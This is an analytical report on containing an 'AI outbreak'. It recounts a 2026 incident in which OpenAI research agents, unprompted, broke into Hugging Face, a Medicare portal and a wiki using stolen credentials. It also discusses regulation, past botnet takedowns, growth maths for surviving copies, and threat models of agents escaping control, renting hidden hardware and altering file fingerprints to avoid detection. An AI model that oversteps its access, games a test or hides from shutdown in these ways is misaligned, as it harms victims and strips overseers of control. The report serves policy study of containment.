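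Australia's government went further, setting up a taskforce and ordering an urgent review in September. In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all of the review's more than 15 recommendations. AI companies will have to report immediately when a model acts outside their control, and let others evaluate their models. The government will also consider changes to criminal law for serious cases. Infobae points out that the announcement set no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model is out of control. That definition matters because OpenAI's delay over the wiki came partly from deciding what kind of incident it was.

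Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that a new regulator will be able to impose penalties. Models that anyone can download will also have to be evaluated. In September the responsible minister hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026, but the government now plans to introduce it in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Until the law takes effect, companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents.

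### How far the incident resembles an AI outbreak

For Hugging Face, the attack looked much like an AI outbreak because the agents had no known operator, worked together, and moved their control servers from one public service to another. The company could still fix its own security flaws and revoke its own credentials. In a larger outbreak, thousands of organizations would have to do the same, many with fewer resources. The administrator of the German wiki, for example, could only delete pages while agents wrote new ones.

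Hugging Face and OpenAI recognized the attack by comparing credentials, server names and an account at a third company. Victims of an outbreak could begin to coordinate in the same way, by comparing these kinds of evidence to find out whether they were dealing with the same agents. However, there would be many more victims, and they would need to know whom to contact.

Because the models ran on computers OpenAI controlled, the company could stop the agents at the source once it knew what was happening, whatever country their targets were in. Nobody could do this if copies were running on strangers' machines. OpenAI also had records of its agents' actions and reasoning, which allowed it to trace the Medicare break-in two months later. Investigators of an outbreak of such copies might have only the traces left on victims' computers.

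Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped only because they ran out of time or computing budget. A copy that had found its own computer and power supply would not have those limits. OpenAI's evidence also suggests that the agents were focused on passing a test. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to remove agents that were trying to keep themselves running.

OpenAI expects many other companies' models to reach comparable abilities soon, including models that anyone can download. The developer of a downloadable model could not shut down runaway agents as OpenAI did.

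## Whether companies could stand in for states after an AI outbreak

To end an AI outbreak, somebody would have to find and remove copies of the AI on other people's machines in many countries. The table shows how companies and states divided similar work in the main cases since 2009. Most of the figures come from the companies. "None reported" is weak evidence that there was no harm, because outsiders rarely checked.

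| Case | Speed | Legal basis | Countries reached | Share disabled | Time to recovery | Harm to third parties from the response | What states contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | About three weeks to recruit the registries | Voluntary agreement | About 110 domain endings, most of them national | Nearly all domain names, but no malware | One week, through direct connections between machines | A few legitimate sites briefly offline | Research money, later some arrests |
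| Waledac, 2010 | 48 hours after the order | US civil order | Worldwide, through a US registry | All known domains | No recovery reported | One uninvolved owner's domain offline | A court |
| No-IP, 2014 | Not stated | US civil order | Worldwide | Not measured | Domains back with No-IP within days | Up to five million users cut off | A court |
| Strontium, 2016–2022 | One day for seven domains in 2022 | US civil order and court monitor | Worldwide, for US-run domains only | Unknown | New domains throughout | None reported | A court |
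| Trickbot, 2020 | Under three hours for some servers | US civil order, requests to foreign hosts | Not stated; servers in four countries stayed up | 94% of known servers | About four months | None reported | A court, separate military attacks, later arrests and sanctions |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | 53 days to end the use of stolen keys | Cancelled keys, then a US civil order | Worldwide, on Microsoft's service | All known stolen keys | Similar trade continued elsewhere | None reported | A court; no known arrests |
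| Lumma, 2025 | Not stated | US civil order, voluntary help | United States, Europe and Japan | About 2,300 domains, share unknown | One to two months | None reported | US seizures, Europol |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Ten days | Terms of service | Worldwide, on Anthropic's service | Not disclosed | Unknown | None reported | Contact with unnamed authorities |
| EvilTokens, 2026 | Seven months after the service's launch | US civil order, voluntary help | Not stated | 50 sites and over 150 supporting domains | Too early to tell | None reported | A court, two arrests in Britain |
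| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Ten days from first alert to last shutdown | OpenAI's control of its own computers | All, because the models ran at OpenAI | All known versions of the research models | No return reported | None reported | Nothing towards containment |

Companies got the most complete results when a single firm ran the service that the attackers needed. When companies depended on other firms, some servers or domains usually survived. Companies did not remove a program from nearly all the infected machines owned by other people in any of these cases, as they would need to do to stop an AI outbreak.

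### The case for relying on companies

A government trying to stop an outbreak would still have to turn to the companies that run the infrastructure. A cloud provider can delete copies of the AI from its machines in every country at once, while a state might wait months for another state to seize a single server.

Companies are also likely to notice an outbreak first. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out what happened in the July break-in without help from any government, whereas OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal moved slowly even inside the Australian government.

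Companies could reach more computers through software updates than through any court order. Security programs already delete known malware from computers whose owners have agreed to this. The developer of an escaped model could send security firms a digital fingerprint of its files, and their programs could look for those files on hundreds of millions of machines. The weights of a capable model take up many gigabytes, so they are harder to hide than ordinary malware. An agent could alter or compress the files to change the fingerprint, but security firms have long dealt with malware that does this.

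Private firms have also worked around hostile or distant governments. China's domain registry blocked Conficker's domain names at the request of a technical body, without a treaty. In the Nitol case, a settlement with a Chinese businessman brought in China's national computer emergency team. Some foreign hosts disabled Trickbot servers within hours of a request. A registry engineer may agree to a colleague's request even if the engineer's foreign ministry would refuse the same request from Washington.

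Formal cooperation between states is also a poor alternative at present. The UN convention is far from entering into force, and neither cybercrime treaty was written for ordering takedowns abroad. Critics of the companies therefore need to compare what the companies do with the cooperation that now exists, which would probably be too slow for a fast-moving outbreak.

### Where the companies' reach ends

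Some hosts would refuse to help, including bulletproof hosts, whose business is to ignore such requests. Other networks can block these hosts, which helps contain the outbreak, but copies of the AI behind the block keep running and can look for another way out.

Copied weights on private hardware are a harder problem, because no provider has an account to close. METR, one of the organizations that reviewed the Hugging Face attack, found no decisive barrier to large numbers of AI agents escaping human control, earning money, obtaining computers and avoiding shutdown in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024). Agents that captured 5% of the market for business email compromise, the fraud that EvilTokens made easier, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could rent machines through shell companies or buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated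 made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running AI models. Competent agents could probably hide most of their machines from the authorities by spreading them across many small sites.

METR's conclusion rests on estimates and conversations with experts, and it assumes the agents are skilled criminals. No known agent has supported itself this way. But OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and other people's machines in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, so parts of the scenario are no longer speculative. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the American think tank RAND, recommend stronger protection of model weights. That would help most before an outbreak, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

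The lawsuits that Microsoft has used since Waledac would also be poorly suited to an outbreak. They target real people, named as John Does, but nobody would be in charge of a runaway agent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access, so a court would have to decide whose intention counts. American trademark law allows a plaintiff who cannot find a domain name's owner to sue the domain name itself, but only if the name misuses a brand.

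This gap seems easier to close than the others. Many hosts would act without an order, prosecutors can seize domains as tools of a crime, and a legislature could let judges issue orders against infrastructure that nobody controls. Such a law would need to protect other people who use the same infrastructure, since the judge in the No-IP case heard only one side even though there was an owner who could have been heard.

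The developer of the escaped model would know better than any other company what the model's files look like and how the agents tend to behave. It would also have the most to lose from speaking, since it could face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. OpenAI was quick to admit responsibility for the Hugging Face attack but slow to disclose the Medicare and wiki cases. Such delays set other defenders back just as much if they come from confusion rather than a wish to hide something. Outsiders can discover the truth, as the Nightingale collective did with the wiki, but they are unlikely to have the model's fingerprint.

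Foreign distrust of American firms has grown since 2009. Nayara Energy lost its email over European sanctions that India does not recognize, and the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software. If an American developer now asked Chinese cloud companies to search their customers' machines for its model, Alibaba might reasonably suspect that the search would reveal its own research. Alibaba runs one of China's largest clouds, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude. American firms would have similar doubts about a search program from China. A neutral technical body could pass on the fingerprints, as ICANN passed on Conficker's domain names, but it would need to exist and have both sides' trust before the emergency.

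### How quickly an outbreak could grow back

This calculation is illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast an AI outbreak would spread. Suppose a takedown leaves a fraction r of N copies running. If the remaining copies double every T days, there are N × r × 2^(t/T) copies after t days. The outbreak is back to its old size when r × 2^(t/T) = 1, which happens after T × log2(1/r) days.

Microsoft's Trickbot operation left about 6% of the known servers running. If a takedown left the same fraction of an AI outbreak running (r = 0.06), the outbreak would need log2(1/r), or about four, doublings to recover. That would take about 4T, where T is the doubling time. The table includes other values of r, and its last column assumes a doubling time of one week.

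| Copies removed | Fraction left, r | Time to old size | If T = 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1T | 7 days |
| 94% | 0.06 | 4.1T | 28 days |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.6T | 47 days |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 10T | 70 days |

Finding 99.9% of the copies instead of 94% would be far harder and would delay their recovery by only six more weeks, because each halving of the number left delays recovery by one doubling time.

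Defenders could instead repeat the takedown every D days, removing a share q of the copies each time. If the copies double every T days, their number grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) between takedowns, so each cycle of growth and takedown multiplies it by (1 − q) × 2^(D/T). The outbreak shrinks only if that product is less than 1, which requires q to be greater than 1 − 2^(−D/T).

| Interval between takedowns, if T = 7 days | Share that each takedown must exceed |
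|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.4% |
| 7 days | 50% |
| 14 days | 75% |
| 28 days | 94% |
| 70 days | 99.9% |

Frequent, modest removals therefore work better than rare, thorough ones. One lawsuit every ten weeks, roughly Microsoft's recent pace, would have to remove nearly every copy, while daily security updates would be enough if they found a tenth of the copies. Of the measures companies already use, account shutdowns, copyright notices and updates can come closest to a daily pace.

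All this assumes that defenders can reach any copy. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 copies run on private machines beyond any company's reach. Companies immediately delete the other 9,900, or 99%, and then delete every new copy that appears where they can reach it. If the 100 hidden copies can spread to more machines of the same kind and double every week, there will be 10,000 again after 47 days. All of them will be out of reach, so q will be zero however thorough the companies are.

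The result depends on whether the hidden part can grow by itself. If its copies could spread only to rented servers, companies could delete each new one, and the hidden part would stay at 100. It would also stop growing if it ran out of suitable machines or money. So fixing the flaws that let agents into new computers, or making it harder for them to buy hardware, could matter more than another round of deletions. Conficker's author lost control of most of the worm, but it kept spreading for over a year because it needed no instructions to infect more machines.

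A real outbreak would slow down as easy targets ran out, rather than double at a constant rate, and both the agents and the defenders would change their methods. Early delays would still be harmful. OpenAI warned about the Medicare portal 83 days after the break-in. If copies doubled every week, one copy would become about 3,700 in that time.

### Clean-up by the police

With few exceptions, states have so far run the operations that reach private machines without the owners' consent. In April 2021, for example, an FBI operation targeted web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server through a web page. Hackers had placed them on Microsoft Exchange email servers through flaws that Microsoft patched on 2 March. Many owners removed the shells themselves, but hundreds did not, and some probably did not know how.

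The FBI obtained a warrant from a federal court in Houston. Under a rule in force since 2016, one American judge can authorize searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Agents connected to each shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell. According to the Justice Department, they did not patch the flaws or look for other malware, so an owner who did nothing remained vulnerable. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards. The department announced the operation six weeks after Microsoft released its patches. In an outbreak that doubled weekly, the number of copies would have grown 64-fold in that time.

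Police went further against Emotet, the botnet that helped to spread Trickbot. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Ukraine, took over its servers. The Justice Department said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers. The malware regularly fetched updates from those servers, so the police replaced the update with their own file, which cut the computers off from the criminals and, on 25 April, uninstalled the malware. The file went to infected machines in many countries, which raises the question of whether each country had agreed to let foreign police change its citizens' computers.

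Emotet's return that November, with Trickbot's help, shows that cleaning machines does not prevent new infections. But the criminals had to infect a new set of computers, whereas after a domain seizure the old malware stays in place and may respond to a new owner.

In a later case, a company and several states divided such a clean-up between them. In 2023 Sekoia, a French security firm, paid $7 for the internet address that a version of the PlugX spying program used as its control server. Over six months, about 2.5 million addresses connected to it. Sekoia had worked out how to make PlugX delete itself and had the technical means to clean machines almost everywhere. It let national authorities decide whether to clean the machines in their own countries, so the clean-up covered only the states that agreed to it. France started in July 2024, and the Justice Department reported in January 2025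 that the FBI had removed the program from about 4,258 American computers and networks under a series of warrants.

In 2013, Microsoft came close to having the power to remove malware from other people's computers. A court let it send instructions to computers infected with Citadel, but it left the removal to the owners. Only states have arrested operators, searched homes and imposed sanctions. Arrests would not stop a runaway AI agent, though they could stop people who sheltered or sold copies of it.

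In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer considers what options might remain if an AI had already spread around the world. He examines an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI programs that would act against the rogue one. He chose options that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice, and left aside more local measures. Only a state could order the electromagnetic pulse. The pulse would also destroy electronics that people need to stay alive, which is a strong argument for cleaning machines one country at a time while that is still possible.

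### Effects on states' willingness to cooperate

If companies deal with emergencies well enough, governments may see less reason to build anything better. For example, European investigators increasingly send data requests straight to companies, which may have reduced the pressure to repair the formal procedure or ratify the second protocol to the Budapest Convention. But treaties often move slowly for other reasons, and the EU has since written direct requests into law.

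In the takedowns, company action has mostly drawn in friendly states. British police acted on Microsoft's report about EvilTokens, and German authorities joined the action against RedVDS. But in the YAM Store case, Japanese police brought in Microsoft. Companies seem to have replaced some of the slow paperwork between states and given police more cases they could solve.

Years of company lawsuits against state-linked hacking groups have not persuaded the hostile governments behind them to stop, and Trickbot's alleged leader is still believed to be in Russia. Evidence from Microsoft is unlikely to change these governments' behavior as long as they benefit from the hacking.

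Governments have responded more to alarm than to the companies' successes. Australia decided to require reports of AI incidents after OpenAI's late and badly addressed warning. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had withheld from general release, had prompted the U.S. and China to explore an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). An outbreak could therefore make states more willing to cooperate just when they had the least time to work out the details.

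### The US–China incident channel

The idea of an emergency channel was not new. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI risks in California in 2023, and officials met in Switzerland in 2024. According to four people at the Swiss talks, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China naturally sees an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

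After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government describing one for "AI incidents". The lack of detail matters more than the difference in names. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the announcement set no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

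The US-China alert channel was apparently not yet working by mid-November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that the two countries were still establishing it. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as under development on 12 November.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger for a warning between the US and China to be an autonomous agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. He told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold and technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI attack that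 shuts down a hospital. In an outbreak, a warning sent only after a hospital had shut down would come after the point when it was easiest to act.

A call over the channel could reach people who can order Chinese cloud companies to search their machines, which no American firm or court can do, though the call itself would not delete any copies. It could also keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Knowing who or what was responsible proved key to deciding how to deal with other countries. RAND explains that the AI in the exercise had also taken control of robots, drones and systems that run water and power supplies, so a wrong guess could have led to war.

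The channel would have the same main weakness as the companies, since a government can pass on only what it knows. If OpenAI had run into the same problem in China as in Australia, Washington might have had nothing to report for almost three months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not now allow much more than the modest results of the September summit.

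### American plans to authorize company disruption

While it negotiates with China, the US government wants companies to do more outside American networks. Its national cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" with incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role In Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that the strategy did not endorse companies attacking on their own. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) points out that a strategy document cannot amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so the strategy could not have made such attacks legal.

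The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (12 August 2026) sets up a program under which vetted American companies may break into the systems of foreign criminal groups, spy on them, and disrupt or destroy their equipment and data. The companies legally act for the federal government, which is meant to make the program comply with the ban on unauthorized access.

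A company first signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. It can then collect threat information from other firms and propose an operation. Two directors, one from each department, coordinate with each other and must give written approval before the company acts. They cannot approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or one that would amount to a use of force under international law. If the company finds that it has mistakenly hit an American's computer or any system in the United States, it must stop and report this immediately.

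The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract. The memorandum does not provide for paying that money to anyone the operation harms, and it creates no right to sue. A foreign clinic whose server went offline by mistake would be worse off than No-IP, which could at least go to court.

The memorandum covers groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction, and it assumes a group qualifies unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that separating criminals from state hackers could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. The memorandum's assumption reduces that delay but increases the risk that a company unknowingly attacks a foreign intelligence service. CSIS recommends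 a list of approved targets, initial legal protection for companies, and a pilot program that could start with criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

*Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (MTPR, 2026), a public radio report, quotes Arthur Tellis, a former Defense Department staffer, who expects companies to be better at surveillance than at disruption. Some of the industry opposes the plan. *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (Geller, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended it in late September as good for all Americans. The memorandum had called for operating procedures within 60 days, by 11 October. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that payment and protections for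 the companies were still unresolved.

Several related proposals are before Congress. The oldest, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships seize enemy vessels, for use against cybercriminals. Senator Mike Lee and Congressman Tim Burchett introduced a broader version on 15 July, announced in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). Licence holders would post a bond and log their activities. The president could use up to 15% of recovered assets for bounties, and nobody could sue licence holders for actions their letters allowed. Unlike the August memorandum, the bill does not exclude hackers who work for a state.

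The US Senate's defence bill for 2027 contains a narrower plan. Contractors could break into military targets under Cyber Command's direction but not disrupt them, according to *美상원, 민간기업에 군사 해킹 작전 허용 법안 추진*, an article in South Korea's Segye Ilbo based on Bloomberg's reporting. The pilot program would run from March 2027 to the end of 2030.

Other states may respond by doing the same. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilizing civilians for national defence 16 days after Trump's memorandum. The revision must have been in preparation for longer than that, so it was hardly a response. Even so, if both countries treat their technology companies as part of their forces, a Chinese host will have less reason to believe that an American company's request to delete an AI agent has no other purpose.

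None of these plans would fit an outbreak well. The August program is for acting against foreign groups that commit crimes. A runaway agent is not obviously a group, nor is it obviously foreign if an American company built it. Many copies would run on innocent people's computers, some of them in the United States, where the company would have to stop. A government could change the definition quickly, but it would still be authorizing an American company to break into a stranger's computer in another country, where the police might have removed the program if asked.
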